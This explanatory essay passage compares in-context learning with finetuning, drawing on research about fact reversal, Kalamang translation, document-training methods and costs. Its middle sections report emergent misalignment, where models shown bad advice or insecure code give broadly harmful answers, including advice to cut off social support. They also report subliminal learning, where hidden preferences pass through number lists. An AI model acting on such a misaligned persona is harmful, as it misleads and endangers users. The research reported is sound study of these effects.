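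The same experiments support the idea that facts are easy to look up in context. When the researchers supplied the relevant document along with some irrelevant ones, the model reversed the missing facts very well. But it had to learn to do this. When no training document showed a fact together with its reversal, accuracy was only about 12%, even with the right document supplied.

The evidence that models struggle to combine many clues in context is more mixed. Models are much better at finding a passage in a long text than at counting things across it, which fits the claim. So does Ghosh and colleagues' finding that finetuning was better than in-context learning at learning the rules of artificial languages. A side experiment by Lampinen and colleagues also supports this. They invented a mathematical operation called the "derivatoid", which turns *b*ˣ into *x*ᵇ, for example, and has its own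 rules for products. In-context learning did better than finetuning with few examples but hardly improved with more, while finetuning kept improving.

The difference isn't only due to stronger models doing better in context, because the smallest GPT-3 could reverse a fact in its prompt, while the much more capable GPT-3.5 couldn't find the parity values. But the two lines of research also differ in their prompts, scoring and amounts of data, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the question.

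The city documents would allow a cleaner test. Answering "Which numbered city is 16,900 km from Sydney?" requires the model to reverse one stated fact, while answering "What is City 50337?" requires it to combine many. If the hypothesis is correct, the same model with the same documents should answer the first question better in context and the second better after finetuning.

Some existing results don't fit. GPT-3.5 seems to have missed even the parity values it could have worked out from a single document in its context, so having the answer in one document is evidently not enough if the model has to do some algebra to extract it. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, in-context learning did better than finetuning on three of the four tasks with an unstated shortcut, although finetuning had far more examples. GPT-5 learned altered arithmetic from examples in context about as well as from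 an explanation. It could reason in writing before answering, so the difficulty with weak clues may apply mainly to models that have to answer immediately.

The most awkward case is function inversion, where the reversal curse would seem to predict failure but finetuned GPT-3.5 often succeeded.

If Treutlein and colleagues are right that the model drew on what it already knew about inverting functions, it didn't have to reverse anything it had learned from the documents. GPT-3 had no earlier knowledge of Daphne Barrington, so it had only the link that finetuning had created, which ran in one direction.

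## Can finetuning transmit a trait that reading the same data does not?

The models in the previous experiments had to learn facts or rules. Finetuning can also change a model's preferences and behavior, sometimes in ways a reader of the training data would not expect. Researchers described two such cases in 2025, subliminal learning and emergent misalignment. In both cases, the original researchers also put the data in the context, and the model did not pick up the trait. Later researchers produced emergent misalignment in context, but only in some models.

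### A preference hidden in numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered subliminal learning. They gave a model, the teacher, a system prompt (instructions that come before a conversation) saying that it loved a particular animal. The teacher then continued lists of random numbers. Given 145, 267, 389, it might write 412, 533, 654. They filtered out anything that wasn't a properly formatted list and finetuned a student, which was a copy of the original model without the system prompt, on the remaining numbers. The student came to prefer the teacher's animal.

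van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with 10,000 lists per teacher and added other preferences. After training on numbers from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% after training on ordinary lists. The effect was weaker in Gemma 3 4B and almost absent in Ministral 8B. It was also uneven within Qwen, which became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on numbers from teachers that loved them.

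When van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell a teacher's lists of numbers from ordinary ones, its AUC was 0.53, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Cloud and colleagues found that the same kind of data had no such effect when the model only read it in its context. This result is weaker than it may seem because the student usually trains on thousands of lists. At roughly 100 tokens each, 10,000 lists would take up a million tokens, far more than the small models in these experiments can read in context.

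### Why reading the numbers might not be enough

A simplified case shows how unrelated data can carry a trait. Suppose the teacher got its trait from a small change *δ* to its weights. For an input *x*, its outputs then change by about *Jδ*, where *J* is a table of how much each output moves when each weight changes. If a student with the original weights takes one gradient step to match the teacher's outputs, using half the squared error as the loss, its weights change by:

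Δ = *η* *J*ᵀ*Jδ*

Here *η* is the learning rate. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is:

*δ*·Δ = *η*|*Jδ*|²

This can't be negative, so the step moves the student either towards the teacher or perpendicular to that direction, whatever the input is about. Cloud and colleagues proved a more general result of this kind. The argument depends on both models having the same *J*. Training a model with different weights on the same numbers could move it in some other direction.

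Reading the numbers doesn't push a model toward the trait in this way. Nothing in the text refers to cats, and this particular model is only slightly more likely to produce these lists when it has been told to love cats. Even a very clever reader can't work out the animal without knowing how the model's probabilities change with its instructions.

An ideal learner with access to the model's probabilities could identify the system prompt that produced the numbers. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) proved in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* that, with unlimited unfiltered data and some mild conditions, no other system prompt predicts the numbers as well. In their experiments, Qwen's average loss on the lists was 0.516 with its default prompt and 0.410 with the teacher's. The lists therefore contain information about the prompt, but using it requires comparing the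 model's predictions under many possible prompts, and a forward pass uses only one.

Hu and colleagues also asked GPT-5.4-mini to guess the prompt. They gave it examples of the lists, its earlier guesses, and a score for how well each guess helped Qwen predict the numbers. It never named the animal in 20 runs, even though a guess like "You love cats" should have had a noticeably better score. This is only indirect evidence about in-context learning, because it tests whether a model can identify the trait, not whether it acquires the trait by reading.

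Another method identified the animal in 18 of 20 runs. The researchers kept Qwen's weights fixed and used gradient descent to adjust 128 vectors that stood in for the system prompt. They then asked Qwen to describe its "system prompt" and kept the sentences that best predicted the numbers. The trait can be recovered without changing the weights, as long as gradients from the same model guide the search. In-context learning may fail here more because it lacks this search than because it can't represent what the search finds.

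### Is it a steering vector or a side effect of LoRA?

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue that the student mostly learns a steering vector, a fixed direction added to the model's internal activations. They measured the teacher's vector by averaging the difference between the teacher's activations with the animal prompt and with a neutral one. After finetuning, the student's activations had shifted in a similar direction.

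They also tested whether the vector caused the effect. When they removed it from the teacher while the teacher wrote its numbers, the student acquired almost none of the preference. Undoing the shift along the student's own vector removed more than half of the student's preference, so a single vector explains much but not all of the effect.

On this account, adding a "cat" vector to a model makes it talk about cats and also slightly changes which digits it writes. Filtering removes any mention of cats but leaves the digits. The student can predict those digits better by learning the vector, which also makes it talk about cats. This resembles the single vector that could link a code name to Tokyo, except that the training data here have no visible connection to the concept.

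Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect rose and then fell as they increased the LoRA rank. The cat trait transferred best at rank 8 and the eagle trait at rank 64, while full finetuning transferred neither. The effect also depended on the system prompt. At rank 32, a student trained with Qwen's default prompt mentioned wolves in 50% of answers when tested with that prompt, but in 13% with an empty one. For cats and eagles, most of the effect remained when they applied the LoRA weights only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt.

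The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. The steering-vector paper explains what the student learns, and the LoRA paper focuses more on when the student learns it. Blank and colleagues also found no effect from full finetuning in three models. Nief and colleagues found that the largest single component of the LoRA update reproduced most of the effect at ranks below 64, roughly as expected if the student mainly learns one vector.

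But calling the effect an artifact goes too far, because the earlier failures of full finetuning depended on the training settings. Later experiments with the same Qwen model produced the effect at every rank tested, and with full finetuning, using an adjusted learning rate and more data. Low ranks needed only 10,000 lists, while full finetuning needed hundreds of thousands. At high ranks, repeating the same 10,000 lists for 40 epochs helped less than training on 25,800 different lists for two epochs.

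Finetuning can also fail to transmit a trait that the data clearly contain. Hu and colleagues could identify the teacher's favorite animal from numbers that had almost no effect on Llama 3 students. When they added 16 arbitrary tokens to the students' system prompt in both training and testing, the students picked up the preference. The researchers suggest that finetuning used the extra tokens to store what amounts to a new instruction.

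A test can also miss a trait if it measures the wrong answer. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) measured how training changed the probability of 30 related answers. A teacher that liked emerald could raise the student's probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". In 75% of 900 tests, some other answer gained more probability than the teacher's own. Ideally, an in-context control would therefore measure the probabilities of related answers as well as count how often the model says "cat".

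### Bad examples and broad misalignment

Emergent misalignment starts from data with visible flaws. After Jan Betley and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, the model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reproduced this and found that wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance misaligned the model even more than insecure code did.

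The effect of finetuning depends on the apparent purpose of the examples. When Betley and colleagues presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, most of the broad misalignment disappeared. The original examples plausibly taught the model what kind of assistant to be, as well as how to write insecure code.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports the idea that finetuning draws on a disposition the model already has. The paper identified a small set of directions in a model's activations before finetuning it. Blocking those directions throughout training reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to the original model, without any finetuning, produced misalignment rates of up to 45.4%. If the disposition is already there, a prompt might be able to bring it out as well.

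Betley and colleagues did not see broad misalignment when they put insecure code in the context. Afonin and colleagues later produced it with narrow in-context examples. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) then investigated what the effect depends on.

Gemini 3.1 Pro was given eight examples of either risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, followed by one of 64 questions on various subjects. The test used ten different sets of examples for each kind of advice. When the examples appeared as questions the model had already answered, 30.6% of its new answers were misaligned after the financial advice and 32.3% after the sports advice. When the same advice appeared as documents to consult, the rates were 0.6% and 0.8%. In one case with the question-and-answer format, the model told someone who felt isolated after moving abroad to cut off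 their social support.

The researchers also took one set of eight financial answers and presented it in several ways:

| How the prompt presented the answers | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Questions with the assistant's answers | 37.5% |
| Questions with answers labelled as bad examples | 0% |
| Documents | 0% |
| Documents, with an instruction to continue in the same style | 68.0% |
| A log of the assistant's answers | 3.9% |
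| The same log, with an instruction to continue in the same style | 52.3% |

The instruction to continue had no such effect when the advice was safe, so the effect required both harmful examples and a reason for the model to imitate them.

This makes it harder to say what "the same data" means. Finetuning on questions and answers trains the model to produce the answers, so the closest in-context equivalent is a set of question-and-answer examples. Putting the answers in documents changes the task, even if the wording stays the same. A researcher who tested only documents would have concluded that Gemini couldn't pick up the trait in context at all.

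### How far a null result reaches

The effect depends on the model as well as the format. Liu and colleagues found a smaller effect of 10.9 points for financial advice in Grok 4.1, and none in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5. They also tested smaller open models from the Qwen and Mistral families with up to 128 examples and saw no consistent effect. Most of these models refused to follow the pattern or became incoherent.

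More examples don't necessarily make a stronger test. In Gemini, the effect of the financial advice was greatest with two to eight examples and weakened in longer contexts, as the model refused more often. A null result with 128 examples therefore doesn't show that eight would also fail. The subject of the examples matters too, since bad medical advice in context produced misaligned answers only 4.7% of the time. The original failure with insecure code covered only that kind of example, in the models and numbers of shots tested, so it doesn't show that emergent misalignment requires a change to the weights.

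Finetuning also produces misleading null results. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 seemed aligned in ordinary tests after training on a mixture of insecure code and harmless conversations. With a system prompt about coding, they gave more misaligned answers when the mixture had contained more insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost immediately, but that the apparent cure was largely due to differences in response length.

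It is less clear whether the in-context effect and the finetuned effect are the same. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that finetuned models gave more harmful answers to prompts that resembled the training data, with an average correlation of −0.73 between a prompt's distance from that data and the answer's harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models prompted to adopt an evil persona showed no such pattern.

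In Liu and colleagues' experiment, leaving out every question related to money, health, physical risk or similar subjects only lowered Gemini's rate after financial advice from 30.6% to 28.6%. That looks a little more like a change of persona than the finetuned pattern does. But the two studies used different models and questions, and neither compared finetuning with in-context learning on the same examples.

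Subliminal learning gives a better reason to expect reading to fail, because the meaning of the numbers depends on the weights of the model that wrote them, whereas bad financial advice is bad to any reader. To test this, a model with a long context would have to read thousands of its own number lists, and a copy of that model would have to be finetuned on the same lists. Having a stronger model read Qwen's numbers wouldn't be enough.

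## How do the two compare on real books and corpora?

Someone who wants a model to learn from documents usually has a book, company files or a collection of articles. Researchers have compared the two methods on such material mainly by asking models to translate a rare language using a grammar book and to answer factual questions about a fixed collection of texts.

### Learning Kalamang from a grammar book

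Machine Translation from One Book, a benchmark built in 2023 by Garrett Tanzer and colleagues, tests how well a model can translate between English and Kalamang, an endangered language of Indonesia's Karas Islands. Fewer than 200 people speak Kalamang, and there is very little of it online. The model gets a 500-page grammar by the linguist Eline Visser, a word list and a few hundred translated sentences.

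The usual score is chrF, which measures how many short sequences of characters a translation shares with a reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 100. A variant, chrF++, also compares whole words, so word order matters more. A good translation that uses different words from the reference can score poorly on both.

Tanzer learned Kalamang from scratch to provide the human baseline. According to NLP News' *True Zero-shot MT*, he read the grammar for more than ten hours, then translated the test sentences over several weeks with access to the example sentences and the internet. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original language model system scored 45.8 for translation into Kalamang, Tanzer scored 57.0, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 59.1 in 2024 with the entire book in its context window.

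A model surpassed a determined beginner, which is impressive but doesn't mean it could speak Kalamang. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, point out that each test set has only 50 short, easy sentences, and that Tanzer may have learned from the test sentences as he went along.

Later models haven't clearly improved on this. Meta's *Llama 4* page reports that its Maverick model scored 54.0 when translating into Kalamang with half the book in context, and 50.8 with the whole book. When translating from Kalamang, it scored 46.4 with half the book and 46.7 with all of it, so the second half helped little or not at all.

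### Explanations or examples?

A grammar book contains two kinds of text. One explains the rules, for instance that *=at* marks the object of a verb. The other consists of example sentences with translations, such as one saying that a dog ate a fish (*sor=at*). Most examples also have a gloss, a word-by-word analysis in English.

Aycock and colleagues separated the two and tested each with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper model than 1.5 Pro. They pooled the test sentences from both directions into a set of 100 and scored the output with chrF++, so their scores aren't comparable with the ones above.

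| What the prompt contained | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the language | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| The book's explanations | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| The book's examples | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| The example sentences, tidied up, with glosses | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| A few examples chosen to match each word | 38.9 | 33.4 |

Most of the book's benefit came from its examples, although they make up less than a fifth of it. The prompts in the last row averaged about 800 tokens, compared with roughly 100,000 for the book, and gave better translations into Kalamang.

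The explanations alone still raised the score by more than 11 points in each direction. Aycock and colleagues think this gain came mostly from vocabulary. Across their prompts, the share of the test sentences' words that appeared in the prompt predicted the score well, and the explanations added nothing significant beyond that. This is a correlation over a fairly small number of prompts, but they found much the same pattern for Nepali and Guarani. Shaw and colleagues also found that example sentences helped most with Kanuri, which has about 9.7 million speakers, when native speakers judged the translations.

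This fits what happened with labelled examples in long contexts, where models seemed to gain mainly from finding close matches. Applying an abstract rule from a long book to a new sentence is harder. The book's explanations didn't help on a more grammatical task either. When Gemini had to label the grammatical parts of Kalamang sentences, it got 45.4% right with the book's examples alone and 40.1% with the whole book. Adding a short list of the language's features, such as its word order, to the examples raised the score slightly, from 45.4% to 46.1%.

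### Finetuning on the same sentences

Aycock and colleagues also finetuned NLLB, a translation model with 1.3 billion weights, on about 1,200 sentence pairs from the book, which took an hour on one GPU. NLLB scored 34.2 when translating into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book in context and well above the 26.6 that Gemini scored with only those pairs. Into English, NLLB scored 28.6, below Gemini's 33.1.

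NLLB was built for translation, which gave it an advantage, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of finetuning. When the researchers finetuned Gemini itself on the pairs, it scored 6 to 12 points lower than with the same pairs in context. Llama 3.1 8B did better with finetuning when translating into Kalamang, scoring 18.5 compared with 7.3 in context, and the two methods tied when translating into English. But the researchers finetuned the base version of Llama and prompted the instruction-tuned version. Adding glosses to the prompt also raised the in-context score to 20.3, so some of finetuning's lead came from a poor prompt.

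Ravikumar, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation*, used a single model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, for both methods and added two more languages. Tuatschin is a Romansh dialect from Switzerland, and Mandan is a critically endangered language of North Dakota. The researchers also generated new training sentences. They replaced one word of a real example with another from the dictionary, and Gemini adjusted the sentence using rules extracted from the grammar. The chrF++ scores for translating into English were:

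| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Kalamang | Tuatschin | Mandan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without help | 11.3 | 22.3 | 10.5 |
| With sections of the grammar in context | 27.8 | 23.5 | 11.2 |
| Finetuned on real sentences | 12.7 | 26.4 | 13.1 |
| Finetuned on generated sentences, average of 32 versions | 14.7 | 25.4 | 10.4 |
| Finetuned on generated sentences, best of 32 versions | 21.5 | 31.7 | 16.4 |

In-context learning did much better than finetuning on Kalamang, but worse on Tuatschin and Mandan. The researchers suggest that a grammar in context helps most when the model doesn't already know the language. That explanation fits Tuatschin, because Gemini had probably seen related Romansh text. It doesn't fit Mandan, which was about as unfamiliar as Kalamang, yet the grammar hardly helped. Mandan expresses a lot of its grammar within long words, which may make its examples harder to reuse.

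I would not rely much on the size of the gaps. The finetuning was light, with three epochs and the smallest possible LoRA, and picking the best of 32 versions inflates the results in the last row. The test sentences also came from the grammar books, so the in-context scores would be too high if the sections Gemini read still contained any of them.

Finetuning on some languages can even make a model worse at using a grammar for others. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of a small Qwen model on prompts that contained dictionary entries, example sentences and grammar passages. The first was trained to reproduce the correct translations, and the second was trained by reinforcement learning with chrF as the reward. On Romansh varieties from the training data, the first version scored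 60 and the second 52. On five languages from unrelated families, the first averaged 9, compared with 18 for the original model and 27 for the second version.

Its scores on four of those five languages were 6 or less, lower than Gemini gets with no knowledge of Kalamang. The model was probably no longer writing in the right language. In a separate test, removing the dictionary from training and testing lowered the reinforcement-learning version's score for translation into Kalamang by 8.4 points. Removing the example sentences lowered it by 7.3, and removing the grammar passages by only 1.5.

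### Why raw text makes poor training data

The simplest way to finetune a model to answer factual questions about documents is to train it to predict them word by word. This often works badly, even when the model learns the text perfectly.

In *Cartridges*, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) trained a small block of memory to predict the text of a long financial report. The model could then recite the report almost without error, but it was poor at other requests, such as combining figures from different places. The model's weights never changed, so storing facts in the weights can't be the whole problem. Training on the text rewards the model for predicting what comes next in the report's order, but a question rarely starts the way a sentence in the report does. Once the recitation is perfect, the loss is close to zero, so almost no gradient is left for learning anything else.

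Most facts also appear only once or twice in a small collection. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) note in *Synthetic continued pretraining* that a model may need hundreds or thousands of varied statements of a fact to learn it. The internet has that many for linear algebra but not for a company's internal files. The paper found that the benefit of adding more paraphrases of the documents quickly shrank.

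### Writing more about the documents

Yang and colleagues instead had a language model write new text about each document. Their method, EntiGraph, first lists the document's people, places and concepts, then prompts the model to discuss how two or three of them are connected, with the document in context. A document with 30 such items has 435 pairs and 4,060 triplets to discuss.

In one experiment, GPT-4 Turbo generated 455 million tokens of text from 265 articles and short books totaling 1.3 million tokens. Llama 3 8B was trained on the generated text, then answered 4,609 multiple-choice questions without access to the documents. Its accuracy rose by a similar amount each time the quantity of generated text doubled. With all the generated text, training improved accuracy by 80% as much as making the documents available at question time did. For example, if access to the documents had raised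 accuracy from 40% to 60%, training would have raised it to 56%.

That is a good result for a model answering from memory, but it took 350 generated tokens for every original one. GPT-4 Turbo, a much stronger model than Llama, wrote the generated text, so some of the gain may reflect its reading ability. The comparison used retrieval, in which a search program picks relevant passages for the prompt, rather than the whole collection in context. When both models used retrieval, the trained model did better than the original one.

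*Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which models generate their own learning strategies for a set of documents and train on the text these produce. An 8-billion-weight model trained this way scored 66% on a set of factual questions based on Wikipedia and 26% on FinanceBench, a set of questions about financial reports. The relative gains in the paper imply that plain finetuning would have scored about 16% and 10%. The choice of training text therefore made a large difference, but these figures don't show how close the model came to one with the documents in its context.

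*New News* tests a similar method, which Park and colleagues call System-2 finetuning. The model paraphrases each invented news item, explains its implications or writes questions and answers about it, and is then finetuned on what it wrote. The questions and answers worked best, but the dataset has only 75 short items, so it tests drawing consequences from news more than absorbing a large collection.

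In all these methods, in-context learning produces the training data. A model reads a document and writes down what it works out, and finetuning stores the result, as it did when Lampinen and colleagues added inferences to their training data. The success of these methods is therefore weak evidence that gradient steps can replace reading. Because EntiGraph processes one document at a time, it would never write down a conclusion that depends on several, like the identity of City 50337, and finetuning would have to make that connection by itself.

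### Training a stored context

Eyuboglu and colleagues kept the model's weights fixed and trained a compact replacement for the key-value cache, called a cartridge. Normally the cache holds keys and values for every token of a document. With a 128,000-token context, the 70-billion-parameter Llama needs 84 GB of memory to answer one question. A cartridge holds keys and values for perhaps 2,000 virtual tokens. Gradient descent adjusts these keys and values until the model behaves as if it had the whole document in context.

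The training works like this:

1. Take a passage of 512 to 4,096 tokens from the document.
2. Put it in the model's context, with a general instruction such as to ask a question or summarise something.
3. Let the model hold a short conversation with itself about the passage.
4. Show the model the same conversation without the passage, and adjust the cartridge so that its predictions match the ones it made with the passage.

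Written out, with *Z* for the cartridge, training minimises the sum over all tokens of:

KL( *p*(next token | passage, conversation so far) ‖ *p*(next token | *Z*, conversation so far) )

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities. Matching all the probabilities gives the cartridge more information than matching only the token that came next. For example, if the model with the passage gives a date of March a high probability and April a lower one, the cartridge can learn both probabilities. On Kalamang, using this target instead of ordinary next-token prediction on the same conversations raised chrF from 24.9 to 33.5.

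The documents ranged from 100,000 to 484,000 tokens. Each training step used up to 65,536 tokens of new conversation, so a thousand steps could use up to 66 million. On average, cartridges matched in-context learning with 38.6 times less memory, which let a server produce 26.4 times as many tokens per second at its peak.

Cartridges also worked for a text that didn't fit in the context window. The full source of the Kalamang grammar is 484,000 tokens long, and the 8-billion-weight Llama's window holds only 128,000. A cartridge trained on the full source scored 11 points higher than the model did with as much of the beginning as would fit. But it only matched the model's score with a 60,000-token version from which the benchmark's creators had cut irrelevant material.

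The researchers also trained a LoRA on the same conversations in place of the cartridge. At a similar size, it scored 4.5 points lower on Kalamang. Making the LoRA larger also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, from 54.7% to 45.3%, while larger cartridges lowered it only to 54.3%. For a single document, then, there seems to be an advantage in learning by gradient descent without changing the model's weights.

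### Separating the rules that apply

*SIEVE* (Asawa, Dimakis and Zaharia, 2026) uses finetuning to teach a model the contents of a document. It splits the document into separate rules or facts, generates questions that need a few of them, and checks which ones each question needs. The model answers each question with only the needed rules or facts in context, and is then trained to give the same answer with none in context. A person has to supply only three example questions.

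One test asks for the price of a shopping basket under 30 discount rules. After training on about 8,000 generated questions, Qwen3 8B got 36% right without seeing the rules. When the training answers came from a model that had all 30 rules in context, it got 30% right. With up to 16,000 training questions, the trained model also did better than the original with the rules in context, by 37.7% in relative terms.

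A model can evidently train on its own in-context answers and then do better than it did in context. Those answers came from an easier problem, since another step had already picked out the right rules. Llama 3.1 8B showed no such gain and got under 5% with either method. It couldn't apply the rules well enough to produce good training answers.

On Kalamang, SIEVE scored 24.5 chrF, compared with 19.1 for a cartridge and 15.9 with no information about the language. Asawa and colleagues write in one place that SIEVE matches in-context learning and in another that both methods fall short of it. Their cartridge did much worse than in the original experiments, but they used a different model and limited training to 16,000 examples. Cartridges keep improving with more training, so that may have been too few.

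### Learning while reading

Test-time training moves the gradient steps to the moment when the model reads its input. In a simple version, part of the network is a table of numbers *M* that serves as memory. For each token, the network computes a key *k* and a value *v*, then changes the memory so that *k* retrieves something closer to *v*:

new *M* = *M* − *η*(*Mk* − *v*)*k*ᵀ

This is one gradient step on half the squared error, where *η* is the learning rate. Unlike an ordinary key-value cache, which grows with every token, *M* stays the same size however long the text is, so new entries can overwrite old ones.

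Eyuboglu and colleagues described two such designs, TTT and Titans, in 2025. They noted that developers had to train these networks from scratch, that nobody had tested them in large models, and that the networks recalled details less well than ordinary attention. Developers therefore could not yet use either design to add a book to an existing model.

### What it costs

Suppose a company has 100,000 tokens of documents and wants answers about them. The estimates below rest on these assumptions:

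- Reading a million tokens costs $0.30 and writing a million costs $2.50, the prices that LLM Stats' *Model Comparison* lists for Gemini 2.5 Flash.
- Storing text in a cache costs 1.25 times the reading price and reusing it costs a tenth. The cache never expires.
- The trained model has 8 billion weights, and training takes six operations per weight for each token. An H100 chip manages 400 trillion operations per second and costs $3 an hour.
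- Synthetic continued pretraining uses 350 generated tokens per original token. The generating model rereads a 5,000-token document for every 1,000 tokens it writes.
- A cartridge takes half an hour on eight H100s, the time Eyuboglu and colleagues report, and this includes generating the conversations.
- Test-time training here means one pass of ordinary finetuning for each question, after which the new weights are thrown away.

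The questions and answers themselves cost about the same under every method, so the table leaves them out.

| Method | One question | 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Documents in context, no cache | $0.03 | $300 |
| Documents in context, cached | $0.04 | $30 |
| Finetuning on the raw text for ten epochs | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| Test-time training | $0.01 | $100 |
| Cartridge | $12 | $13 |
| Synthetic continued pretraining | $144 | $144 |

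For continued pretraining, writing 35 million tokens costs $87.50 and rereading the documents costs $52.50. The training itself comes to only about $3.50.

Finetuning on the raw text is the method most likely to give wrong answers, although it looks cheap. A cartridge becomes cheaper than uncached context after about 400 questions and cheaper than cached context after about 4,100. Synthetic continued pretraining becomes cheaper than cached context after around 48,000 questions.

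These comparisons favour training somewhat, because the reading and writing prices include a provider's profit and the chip rental doesn't. They also leave out the cost of running a private finetuned model, which matters more. At $3 an hour, one dedicated chip costs $72 a day even if nobody asks anything, which is more than the cost of 10,000 questions with cached documents. Cartridges avoid much of this cost because ordinary servers can load them like any other cache and share the same model between customers.

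The documents also have to stay the same for long enough. If they change every day, each new version costs four cents to cache, while a new cartridge for it costs $12.
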